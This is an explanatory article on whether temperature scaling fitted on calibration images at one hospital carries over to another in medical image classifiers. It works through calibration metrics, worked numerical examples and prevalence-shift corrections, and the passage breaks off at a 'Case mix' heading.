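# Whether Temperature Scaling Fitted at One Hospital Carries Over to Another in Medical Image Classifiers

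## What temperature scaling does and how calibration is measured

A medical image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible finding in an image, such as a chest radiograph. These probabilities are often systematically too high or too low. Temperature scaling corrects them with a single number, the temperature, which engineers choose by comparing the classifier's probabilities with the true diagnoses on a set of labelled images.

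Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and has confirmed on its own patients that about 95 of every 100 radiographs given a probability of 95% do show one. A second hospital installs the same classifier with the same temperature, and a radiologist there has to decide whether a 95% probability is still accurate. The first hospital is the source site and the second is the target site. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) set up this situation with public data in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a collection of radiographs from Stanford, and fitted temperatures on 202 Stanford images kept out of training. They then applied those temperatures unchanged to radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital.

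### From raw scores to probabilities

For each image, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class. These scores, z₁ to z_K for K classes, are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that class. With two classes, disease and no disease, the network often produces a single logit z, and the probability of disease is the sigmoid σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

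A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If it makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right. Calibration depends on the population of images, so a classifier can be calibrated for one hospital's patients but not for another's.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax, so that the probabilities become softmax(z/T). Take an image with logits of 5, 2 and 0 for three classes:

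| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.8 | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| T = 1 (no change) | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| T = 2 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

A temperature above one lowers confidence and a temperature below one raises it. As T grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the predicted class approaches 100%. A hospital whose software shows only probabilities can still apply the method by using their logarithms in place of the logits. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a study of the method's mathematics, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that this gives exactly the same result.

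### Fitting the temperature

The use of this method on deep networks goes back to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the accurate networks of the time were far more confident than their accuracy warranted. Part of their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. During part of its training on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, one network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea of a single scaling number back to the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether a set of yes-or-no forecasts was calibrated.

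The fitting procedure is short:

1. Train the network, then freeze it. Nothing inside it changes from here on.
2. Take the calibration split, a set of labelled images kept out of training, and run it through the network once to get the logits.
3. For a candidate T, find the probability that each image's correct class receives, take minus its logarithm, and average over the images. This average is the negative log-likelihood (NLL).
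4. Keep the T with the lowest NLL.

To see why this works, suppose a two-class network classifies 100 calibration images, each with 95% confidence, and gets 80 right. At T = 1 the NLL is 0.640, most of it from the 20 errors, which each have a loss of −ln(0.05), or about 3. At T = 3 the confidence falls to 73% and the NLL to 0.515. The NLL is lowest, at 0.500, when T = 2.12 and the confidence matches the accuracy of 80%.

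A network's confidence varies across real calibration images, and one temperature cannot correct it for all of them, but the best temperature is still easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and that there is a single best value as long as the network misclassifies at least one calibration image. If it misclassifies none, the NLL keeps falling as T shrinks, so the best temperature is in effect zero, which would raise the confidence of every prediction to 100%. This concerns them when the calibration split is small, because the network may have classified every image correctly by luck. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below one, but this leaves an underconfident classifier uncorrected.

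### What the temperature leaves alone

Dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number does not change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

For two-class tasks the AUC does not change either. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, with 0.5 meaning chance. It depends only on how the images rank, and σ(z/T) rises with z at any temperature. A hospital therefore cannot judge from the AUC whether the temperature is right. Decisions can still change if the clinic acts at a threshold other than 50%. An image with a 5% probability of disease at T = 1 moves to 19% at T = 2, so a clinic that recalls every patient above 10% would now recall this one.

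With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which the confidences of two images are 57.6% and 51.2% at T = 1, but 41.1% and 42.8% at T = 3. Such reversals depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, and they should be rare according to the paper.

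### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The standard diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a deviation based on three images can look as serious as one based on three hundred.

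Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n is the number of images, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of correct predictions in that bin, and conf_m is its average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration by this measure. Most studies use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. Later sections cover how the measure can mislead.

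Studies compute ECE on two different quantities, and readers need to know which. Guo and colleagues used the confidence of the predicted class, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls this the most common form. For two-class tasks many researchers use the probability of disease instead and compare it with the share of images in the bin that show the disease, a version that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) writes out. Take 100 images that fall into three bins:

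| Probability of disease | Images | With disease | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5 points |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |

On the probability of disease, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09.

ECE can also be computed on the predicted class. The 60 images at 10% become predictions of "no disease" with 90% confidence, and 57 of them are right. They share a bin with the 20 images at 90%, of which 14 are right. The bin therefore has 71 correct predictions out of 80, or 88.75%, against a confidence of 90%. Its gap is 1.25 points, and the total ECE is 0.8 × 0.0125 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.03. The first calculation gave 0.09 for the same predictions. The second gives a lower value because underconfidence in the "no disease" predictions offsets overconfidence in the "disease" predictions when they share a bin.

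The way ECE is calculated varies, even within single papers. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 15 pretrained image models, uses the confidence of the predicted class for skin and eye images. For chest radiographs, where one image can show several findings, it averages the ECE over the labels. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (Güneş, 2026) instead averages the probabilities of five chest radiograph findings and then computes a single ECE, which Güneş describes as an approximation. ECE values from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both state how they calculated it.

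The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for none. For the 100 images above it is 0.132, while a classifier that gave every patient the average risk of 27% would score 0.197. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, groups it with the NLL among the proper scoring rules, which are designed to evaluate predicted probabilities. It reflects discrimination as well as calibration, so a worse Brier score at a second hospital may only mean that the classifier separates sick from healthy patients less well there. Some authors sum the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the score in a two-class task.

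All three probabilities of disease in the example are too high, an error that temperature scaling corrects poorly. A temperature above one would lower the 90% and the 60% but raise the 10%. Platt scaling, an older method for two-class problems, replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and fits both the slope a and the intercept b on the calibration split. A negative intercept lowers every probability of disease at once. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling of a two-class task is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero and a equal to 1/T.

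### Results within a single dataset

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling mostly on everyday photographs and text. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A far more flexible correction, which fits a full matrix of numbers, overfitted the calibration split and raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%.

Temperature scaling has also improved calibration on medical images. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained a Swin-Tiny network to separate normal from abnormal cells in 917 images. They used five-fold cross-validation, and in each round they set aside 15% of the training portion as the calibration split and measured the results on images used for neither training nor fitting. The average ECE fell from 0.0527 to 0.0247, while accuracy and AUC stayed the same to four decimals.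 The average temperature was 0.655, so the network had been underconfident. They had trained it with label smoothing, which rewards probabilities slightly below 100% and may well have caused the underconfidence.

*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), by the same authors, reports a larger improvement: the ECE of a Swin-Tiny network on 962 cervical cytology images fell from 0.0726 to 0.0037. This result deserves less weight because the network made only three errors and each calibration split held roughly 115 images, so many of the splits probably contained no errors. When a split contains no errors, the fit drives the temperature towards zero, which pushes confidence close to 100%. That produces a tiny ECE for a classifier that is right 99.7% of the time, but it would make the classifier overconfident on any set of images where it is right less often.

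Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse when the hospital stays the same. Güneş fitted temperatures for two networks on a three-class selection from HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. For ResNet-18, the fit gave T = 1.371, and the ECE on the test images fell from 0.1189 to 0.0585. For EfficientNet-B0, it gave T = 0.837, and the ECE rose from 0.0427 to 0.0643. Fitting to the validation images raised EfficientNet-B0's confidence, which was apparently the wrong correction for the test images. Güneş had split the data so that no lesion appeared in more than one part, and he notes that this made the validation and test images differ somewhat. Each result comes from a single training run.

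Aboshosha, Ul Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, found a smaller increase on photographs of skin lesions with ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose mean ECE over five folds rose from 0.077 to 0.085. The mean for a larger network, ViT-B/16, fell from 0.094 to 0.081. Each fold had fewer than 200 test images, so differences of this size may be noise. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, the ECE rose from 0.075 to 0.108 in one fold and fell from 0.093 to 0.080 in the next.

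An older and broader comparison suggests that temperature scaling is less reliable when a classifier is already close to calibrated. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification*, applied it to four networks on each of four medical datasets. The mean ECE fell from 0.1006 to 0.0427. All eight networks that started above 0.11 improved, most of them by a wide margin. Of the eight that started below 0.04, six got worse, and one of these went from 0.0102 to 0.0814. These networks had little miscalibration to correct, so fitting the temperature to the quirks of a particular calibration split can easily add more error than it removes.

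In all these experiments, the calibration split and the test images came from the same collection. Guo and colleagues stated that the method assumes the training, validation and test images all follow the same distribution.

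## What a fitted temperature depends on and when it should carry over

Temperature scaling assumes that calibration and test images follow the same distribution, which is never exactly true of images from two hospitals. How much this matters depends on how the two sites differ. The fitted temperature depends on how large the logits are on the calibration images and how often the classifier is right at each size. A source-fitted temperature, meaning one fitted at the source site and used unchanged elsewhere, is therefore unsuitable when logits of the same size correspond to a different accuracy at the target site.

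### The fitting condition

The derivation is easier with b = 1/T, the number that multiplies the logits. For an image with logits z₁ to z_K and correct class y, the loss is

−ln p_y = −b·z_y + ln[exp(b·z₁) + … + exp(b·z_K)]

As b changes, the first term has slope −z_y. The second has slope p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K, where the p's are the scaled probabilities. This sum is the expected logit, the average of the image's logits weighted by the probability that the classifier gives each class. Averaging over the calibration images gives the slope of the NLL:

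slope = average expected logit − average logit of the correct class

Mattei and Loureiro show that the second derivative is the average variance of an image's logits under the scaled probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, which is why the NLL is convex in b. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

average logit of the correct class = average expected logit

Guo and colleagues stated this condition in the supplement to their paper. In Mattei and Loureiro's equivalent reading, the classifier's average loss at the best temperature equals the average loss it would have if its own probabilities were true. An overconfident classifier has a higher loss than its probabilities imply.

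With two classes the condition becomes simpler. Let m be the size of an image's single logit, ignoring its sign, so that the confidence is σ(bm). Let c be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The condition is then

Σ m × σ(bm) = Σ m × c

The best temperature therefore makes average confidence equal to accuracy, with each image weighted by the size of its logit. An error at a logit of 6 counts three times as much as an error at a logit of 2.

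In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) dropped the weights and chose the temperature at which plain average confidence equals accuracy. Across eight combinations of network and photograph collection, the two methods gave similar temperatures. One network had a temperature of 1.37 with the NLL and 1.38 with the simpler rule, and the largest disagreement was 2.14 against 2.28. For most purposes, we can think of the fit as matching average confidence to the source accuracy.

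### Which way the temperature should move

Engineers with labelled images from the target site can use the same slope to check a source-fitted temperature. They compare the average logit of the correct class with the average expected logit at the current temperature. If the correct-class average is lower, the classifier is overconfident at that site and T has to rise. If it is higher, the classifier is underconfident and T has to fall.

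This works because the expected logit can only go up as b goes up, which *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) proves. That paper concerns segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel of an image, and it uses the same comparison to define overconfidence and underconfidence. It also covers the case where the average logit of the correct class is no higher than the plain average of all the logits. The best b is then zero, and every class gets the same probability. For a two-class classifier, this happens when the gaps between the two logits add up to at least as much over the wrong predictions as over the right ones.

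### An example with logits of one size

Suppose a two-class classifier outputs a logit of 4 when it predicts disease and −4 when it does not. Its confidence is then σ(4), or 98.2%, on every image. If it is right on 95% of the source site's calibration images, the fitted temperature T satisfies σ(4/T) = 0.95, so T = 4/ln(19) ≈ 1.36.

At the target site, the same classifier is right only 80% of the time. With T = 1.36, its confidence there is still 95%, which is 15 points above its accuracy. Without temperature scaling, the gap would have been 18.2 points. Matching confidence to accuracy there would require T = 4/ln(4) = 2.89.

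In this example, the slope gives the correct direction for changing T. Each image has a logit of 4 for the predicted class and 0 for the other. At the target site, the correct class has an average logit of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2, while the expected logit at T = 1.36 is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The average is lower than the expected logit, so T has to rise. At T = 2.89, both are 3.2.

The result at the target site depends heavily on how accurate the classifier was at the source. In every row below, the target accuracy is 80%:

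| Source accuracy | Source-fitted T | Confidence at target | Gap at target | NLL at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.31 | 85% | 5.0 points | 0.509 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 95% | 15.0 points | 0.640 |
| 98.2% | 1.00 | 98.2% | 18.2 points | 0.818 |
| 99% | 0.87 | 99% | 19.0 points | 0.929 |

The row with T = 1.00 also shows the result without temperature scaling. In each row, fitting changes the confidence from 98.2% to the source accuracy. This corrects the error at the source, and it helps at the target only to the extent that the same error is present there. A classifier that was overconfident by 3.2 points at the source becomes 3.2 points less overconfident at the target, a small improvement on an error of 18.2 points. A classifier that was underconfident at the source gets a temperature below one, which makes its overconfidence at the target worse.

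All four rows assume that accuracy falls at the new hospital. If the target images are easier, temperature scaling can make calibration worse. With a source accuracy of 95% and a target accuracy of 98%, the unscaled classifier's confidence is off by only 0.2 points, but a temperature of 1.36 makes it underconfident by 3 points.

The choice of measure also affects how useful the source-fitted temperature looks. Raising T from 1.00 to 1.36 removes less than a fifth of the gap, but it takes the NLL more than halfway to its minimum of 0.500. The NLL is very high for errors made with near-certainty, so even a modest cut in confidence lowers it a lot.

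*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) found a similar mix of help and harm outside medicine. Bahi tested graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, on five public datasets after adding noise to the target data. The source-fitted temperature lowered the ECE on four datasets, in one case from 0.132 to 0.052 and in another only from 0.085 to 0.075. On the fifth, roman-empire, it raised the ECE from 0.145 to 0.206. An oracle temperature, fitted with all the target labels, brought the ECE to 0.024 or below on every dataset. At the low end of the noise range Bahi tested, average confidence on roman-empire was about 7 points below accuracy. This suggests that the source classifier was underconfident, as in the last row of the table, though it is only one dataset.

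### When a temperature should carry over

The source-fitted temperature fails in the example because a logit of size 4 means 95% accuracy at one hospital and 80% at the other. It would have worked if the logit had meant the same at both. When logits vary in size, a temperature is sure to carry over if two conditions hold together. Images with the same logits must have the same outcome frequencies at the two sites:

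P(class k | logits z) at the source = P(class k | logits z) at the target

A temperature fitted at the source hospital gives the right probabilities at the target hospital if two conditions hold for every class and for all the logits that occur at the target. First, images with the same logits must have the same probability of belonging to each class at both hospitals. Second, the fitted temperature must turn those logits into the right probabilities at the source. A difference in disease prevalence or scanners can break the first condition.

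Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call a two-class classifier invariant when the same score goes with the same outcome frequency at every site. They prove that a single correction of the scores can calibrate an invariant classifier at all the sites. Conversely, a classifier that is calibrated at every site must be invariant. In their example, patients who all receive a 90% probability of illness turn out to be ill in 85% of cases at one hospital and 95% at another. Any correction that uses only the score must give all these patients the same new probability, so it will be wrong for at least one hospital.

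The correction in this proof need not be a temperature. Often no single temperature gives the right probabilities at the source for logits of every size. The fitted T is then a compromise that depends on how many images have logits of each size.

The best temperature depends on how common each logit size is, so it can differ between two hospitals even when the classifier is equally accurate at each logit size in both. Suppose that at both hospitals a classifier is right on 80% of images with logits of size 2 and on 85% of images with logits of size 4. If the source hospital has equal numbers of each, its best temperature is 1.98. If 90% of the target hospital's images have the smaller logits, its best temperature is 1.56. Using 1.98 at the target gives an ECE of 0.063, compared with 0.024 using 1.56.

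### Why it is not enough that the disease looks the same

If a disease looks the same at two hospitals, one might expect a given logit to correspond to the same probability of disease at both. In covariate shift, the mix of images differs between sites, but any particular image has the same chance of showing disease at both. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) gives two hospitals with different patient populations as an example.

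Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show that an imperfect classifier's calibration can fail to carry over even when any given input has the same chance of a positive outcome at the source and the target. They generated artificial data with this property, trained a small network on the source data, and calibrated it there with isotonic regression, a more flexible method than temperature scaling. Among points with a predicted probability of 70–80%, 70–80% were positive at the source, but nearly all were positive at the target. Their reliability diagram shows that calibrating on source data can make target predictions worse than leaving them uncalibrated.

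Very different images can have the same logit. Suppose the classifier with logits of size 4 is right on 98% of patients with otherwise healthy lungs and on 80% of patients with scarred lungs. Its accuracy is then 95% at a source hospital where one patient in six has scarring, and 80% at a specialist hospital where every patient does. The best temperature rises from 1.36 at the first hospital to 2.89 at the second, even though the probability of each diagnosis given an image is the same at both.

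Pampari and Ermon also express this as a theorem. Under covariate shift, the average loss at the target equals the average loss at the source once each source image is weighted by how much more common such images are at the target. The weighting leaves the loss on each image the same at any given temperature, but it generally changes which temperature minimizes the average. It also requires that images like the target's occur at the source. Park and colleagues make a similar assumption, which is hard to meet if the second hospital sees kinds of patients that the first never did.

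### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Even if a hospital finds that the classifier has the same 95% accuracy on its own patients as at the source, the source-fitted temperature may be wrong, because the best temperature also depends on the size of the logits. The source-fitted 1.36 would be correct if all the logits still had size 4. But suppose the target's images produce logits of size 6 with the same accuracy. The best temperature is then 6/ln(19) = 2.04, and using 1.36 would give a confidence of 98.8%.

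A formula that Bahi derives makes the point more generally. Suppose the two classes are equally common and their logits follow bell curves with means m and −m and the same variance s². At a logit of t, the first curve is exp(2mt/s²) times as high as the second. The true probability of the first class is therefore σ(2mt/s²), and comparing this with σ(t/T) gives

T = s²/(2m)

Accuracy depends only on the ratio m/s. With m = 3 and s = 3, accuracy is 84% and the best temperature is 1.5. With m = 6 and s = 6, accuracy is still 84%, but the best temperature is 3. If the noise s grows while m stays fixed, accuracy falls and the best temperature rises.

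Networks with similar accuracy can have quite different fitted temperatures. On CIFAR-100, Clarté and colleagues fitted temperatures of 1.73 and 2.14 to two networks with accuracies of 72.7% and 73.6%, respectively. This is only an analogy for one network at two hospitals, because it compares different networks on the same data.

Even equal accuracy and identical logits together do not guarantee transfer, because the errors may fall in different places. Suppose half the images at each hospital have logits of size 2 and half have logits of size 4:

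| Size of logit | Confidence at T = 1.82 | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Average | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The fitted temperature of 1.82 is exactly right at the source. At the target, the classifier is underconfident by 5 points on half the images and overconfident by 5 points on the other half. These errors cancel in the average, so comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would not reveal them. Refitting on target labels gives T = 1.98, as in the earlier example with the same accuracies, but the ECE stays at about 0.05 because no single temperature can raise one group's confidence and lower the other's.

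### Why a good ECE at the source is no evidence

In the example with logits of size 4, the fit brings the source ECE to zero whether the source accuracy is 85%, 95% or 99%, but the gap at the target is 5, 15 or 19 points, respectively. A low ECE on fresh source images shows that the fit worked at the source, but it contains no information about outcomes at the target because it is calculated without target labels.

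A poor ECE at the source is no better as a guide. Suppose a classifier's logits all have size 2, so its confidence is 88%, and it is right on 95% of source images and 88% of target images. Before scaling, its ECE is about 0.07 at the source and close to zero at the target, where the drop in accuracy cancels its underconfidence. Correcting the source error would create a 7-point error at the target.

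When the two hospitals need different temperatures, no single T is best for both. The source NLL normally has a single minimum, so moving T from there towards the target's best value raises the source NLL. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, and compared many calibration methods. They found a similar trade-off, in which better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on data like the training set. A developer who picks the method with the lowest source ECE may therefore pick a poor one for other hospitals.

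The best evidence on the other side comes from Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They evaluated 180 models on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and on several altered or newly collected versions of it. The kinds of network that were best calibrated on the original photographs also tended to be best calibrated on the other versions. This is a reason to consider source calibration when choosing between network designs, but a much weaker reason to trust a particular temperature, because calibration error still generally grew as the photographs became more corrupted, even after temperature scaling on clean images. Minderer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the ranking of recalibration methods on the original data did not usually predict their ranking on shifted data.

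Calibration at several hospitals would be better evidence that calibration will carry over than a low ECE at one. Wald and colleagues consider classifiers that rely on unstable features, whose link to the disease varies by site, such as technicians' marks on X-rays. For linear classifiers and normally distributed features, they prove that a classifier calibrated at enough sites doesn't rely on unstable features and will also be calibrated at new sites of the same kind. The sites must differ sufficiently from one another, and there must be more than twice as many sites as unstable features, so even one unstable feature requires at least three hospitals.

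## Which differences between hospitals a temperature can correct

A new temperature can fully correct a difference between hospitals only if that difference is a uniform scaling of the logits. In the earlier example, the target hospital's logits were 1.5 times as large at the same accuracy, and raising T from 1.36 to 2.04 corrected this.

A temperature can't correct a constant added to a binary classifier's logits. If the target's scanner adds 1 to every logit, an image that should have a logit of 0 and a 50% probability of disease gets a logit of 1, and σ(1/T) is above 50% at every temperature. The hospital has to subtract the constant, which Platt scaling can do with its intercept. With three or more classes, only constants that differ by class change the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between an image's logits.

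Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the differences between datasets into five kinds. The patients can differ in age or other characteristics, the disease can be more or less common, it can look different in the body, the hospitals can use different scanners or protocols, and the people who label the images can apply different standards. Several usually occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), which compares data from Duke University, Emory University and the company iCAD, lists all five as relevant.

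### Disease prevalence

Prevalence shift has an exact solution if diseased images look the same at both hospitals and healthy images do too. Bayes' rule then splits the log-odds of disease into two parts, where p is the probability of disease given the image and π is the prevalence:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[P(image | disease) / P(image | no disease)] + ln[π/(1 − π)]

The correct log-odds of disease are the sum of two parts. The first depends on the image and is the same at both hospitals. The second is a constant that depends only on prevalence. If 40% of patients have the disease at the source and 16% at the target, the constant falls from −0.41 to −1.66, so the correct log-odds fall by 1.25 for every image.

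The table shows this for a classifier that is calibrated at the source and gives only three possible scores. The target has the same 120 diseased patients as the source but 3.5 times as many healthy ones at each score.

| Score | Source: diseased / all | Target: diseased / all | Correct probability at target | Score after refitting T at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 / 150 | 30 / 450 | 6.7% | 12.4% |
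| 50% | 50 / 100 | 50 / 225 | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 40 / 50 | 40 / 75 | 53.3% | 87.6% |

No temperature can change the score of 50%, because its logit is zero. The 20% score needs a temperature of about 0.53 and the 80% score needs about 10.4, so no single temperature corrects both. Scores between 50% and 78% should drop below 50%, but temperature scaling can't do this because it never changes the predicted class.

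Refitting on all 750 labelled target images gives T = 0.71. This improves the 20% score, which most patients have, but raises the 80% score, whose correct value is 53.3%. The ECE on the probability of disease falls only from 0.19 to 0.15. Target labels help little here because both scores need to fall, and a single temperature cannot lower both.

### Correcting for a known prevalence

A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct the scores directly. With π_s for the source prevalence and π_t for the target prevalence, the corrected probability is

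p′ = (π_t/π_s)·p / [(π_t/π_s)·p + ((1 − π_t)/(1 − π_s))·(1 − p)]

In the example, the two ratios are 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 and 0.84/0.60 = 1.4. A score of 80% becomes 0.32/(0.32 + 0.28), or 53.3%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive this formula for any number of classes and point out that it requires training examples chosen by class alone. They also tested it on artificial data, training small networks on two equally common classes and varying the first class's share of the test data from 10% to 90%. Correcting with the true shares raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of the test data, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. Between 40% and 60%, the gain was at most 0.2 percentage points.

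The source-fitted temperature is still useful here because the formula requires p to be calibrated at the source. The hospital divides the logit by T, then adds the constant, which gives σ(z/T − 1.25) in the example. Adding the constant before dividing would be a mistake, since a temperature of 2 would halve the constant.

The source prevalence can be hard to choose because developers often train the network on equal numbers of diseased and healthy images. Its scores may then reflect a prevalence of 50% even if 40% of the source's patients have the disease, in which case the constant would be −1.66 instead of −1.25. Fitting an intercept along with the temperature at the source avoids this problem, because the average score on the calibration split then equals the share of diseased images in it.

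In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found that temperature scaling alone left errors in the average predicted share of each class on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, even on new images from the same distribution. Adding a constant for each class greatly reduced these errors. Their adaptation method estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled images. For the old prevalence, it uses the classifier's average calibrated prediction on held-out source images. When they used the share of each class among the labels instead, the method performed poorly unless the calibration included the constants.

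*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses a related quantity, the implicit prior, which is the source prevalence that fits the classifier's probabilities. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, it worked at least as well as the true source prevalence.

The hospital can also choose the constant without knowing the source prevalence. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses a labelled pilot sample from the target and chooses the constant that makes the average corrected score equal to the share of positive cases. In the example above, the average uncorrected score at the target is 35%, and a constant of −1.25 lowers it to 16%. This method uses the labels only to count positive cases, so a hospital with a reliable figure for the prevalence among its scanned patients could do the same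 without labelling each image.

Comparing the average score with the prevalence is also a quick check on a classifier's calibration. The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the two, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade answers. In the example, the gap is 19 points, so the calibration error is at least 19 points. A gap of zero doesn't establish calibration, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low.

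### The experiment on 30 medical tasks

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of prevalence on 30 public medical classification tasks. The images included X-rays, MRI scans, retinal photographs, endoscopy and microscopy. Each task had between 1,200 and 121,583 images and two to eight classes.

For each task, the researchers trained a ResNet-34 network on half the images, sampling the classes equally. They used 10% of the images for validation and calibration, and another 10% as a test set in which all classes were equally common. The remaining 30% represented the hospital where the classifier would be used, and from these they drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. In a two-class task, a ratio of 10 means a prevalence of 9% or 91%, so the correct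 log-odds differ by 2.3 from those at equal prevalence.

They compared uncorrected scores with temperature scaling and with affine scaling, which uses a constant for each class as well as a temperature. They fitted both methods with and without class weights. Each class's weight is its prevalence at the target divided by its prevalence in the calibration data. In the earlier example, where disease prevalence is 40% in the calibration data and 16% at the target, the weights would be 0.4 for diseased images and 1.4 for healthy ones.

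Calibration error generally grew as the class frequencies moved apart. Only weighted affine scaling kept it close to zero up to a ratio of 10. The theory predicts this because temperature scaling cannot add a constant, even with the right weights, and unweighted affine scaling fits its constants to the old prevalence. On the 24 two-class tasks, weighted affine scaling also lowered the error rate by an average of 25% relative to uncorrected scores.

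Godau and colleagues turn this into a workflow that needs no labelled images from the target:

1. Estimate how common each class is at the target, for example from medical records or epidemiological studies, and confirm that the disease causes the appearance of the image and not the other way round.
2. Refit the temperature and the constants on the source's calibration data, with the weights described above.
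3. Evaluate the classifier by its expected cost, which combines the rate of each kind of error with its cost and with the target prevalences.
4. For each patient, choose the class with the lowest expected cost. If all errors cost the same, this is the class with the highest probability.
5. Validate the result on real data from the target.

Of 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used any of the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration, the second step. The later journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds evidence that the first step can use prevalences estimated from the data.

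The correction also worked when Godau and colleagues gave it slightly wrong prevalences. But they created the shift by subsampling images from a single collection, so diseased images looked the same in both sets, as the correction assumes. The experiment shows that the correction works when this assumption is true, but it provides little evidence on how often the assumption is true of two real hospitals.

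Breast masses were malignant in 36 of 78 cases in the Duke test set, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 at iCAD. The formula would turn a calibrated 50% probability of malignancy at Duke into 29% at Emory and 99.6% at iCAD. But Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. The iCAD collection probably has only two benign masses because of how someone selected the cases. If they selected by anything besides the diagnosis, the formula no longer applies.

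A hospital cannot detect prevalence shift from the AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of diseased images. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) shows that when a classifier infers a disease from its effects, a change in prevalence alters calibration but not discrimination. He found this pattern when he simulated a diagnostic model at prevalences of 20%, 33% and 50%. His review of published heart-disease models adds little evidence for this, because only 11 of the 342 models he could compare were diagnostic.

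### Case mix

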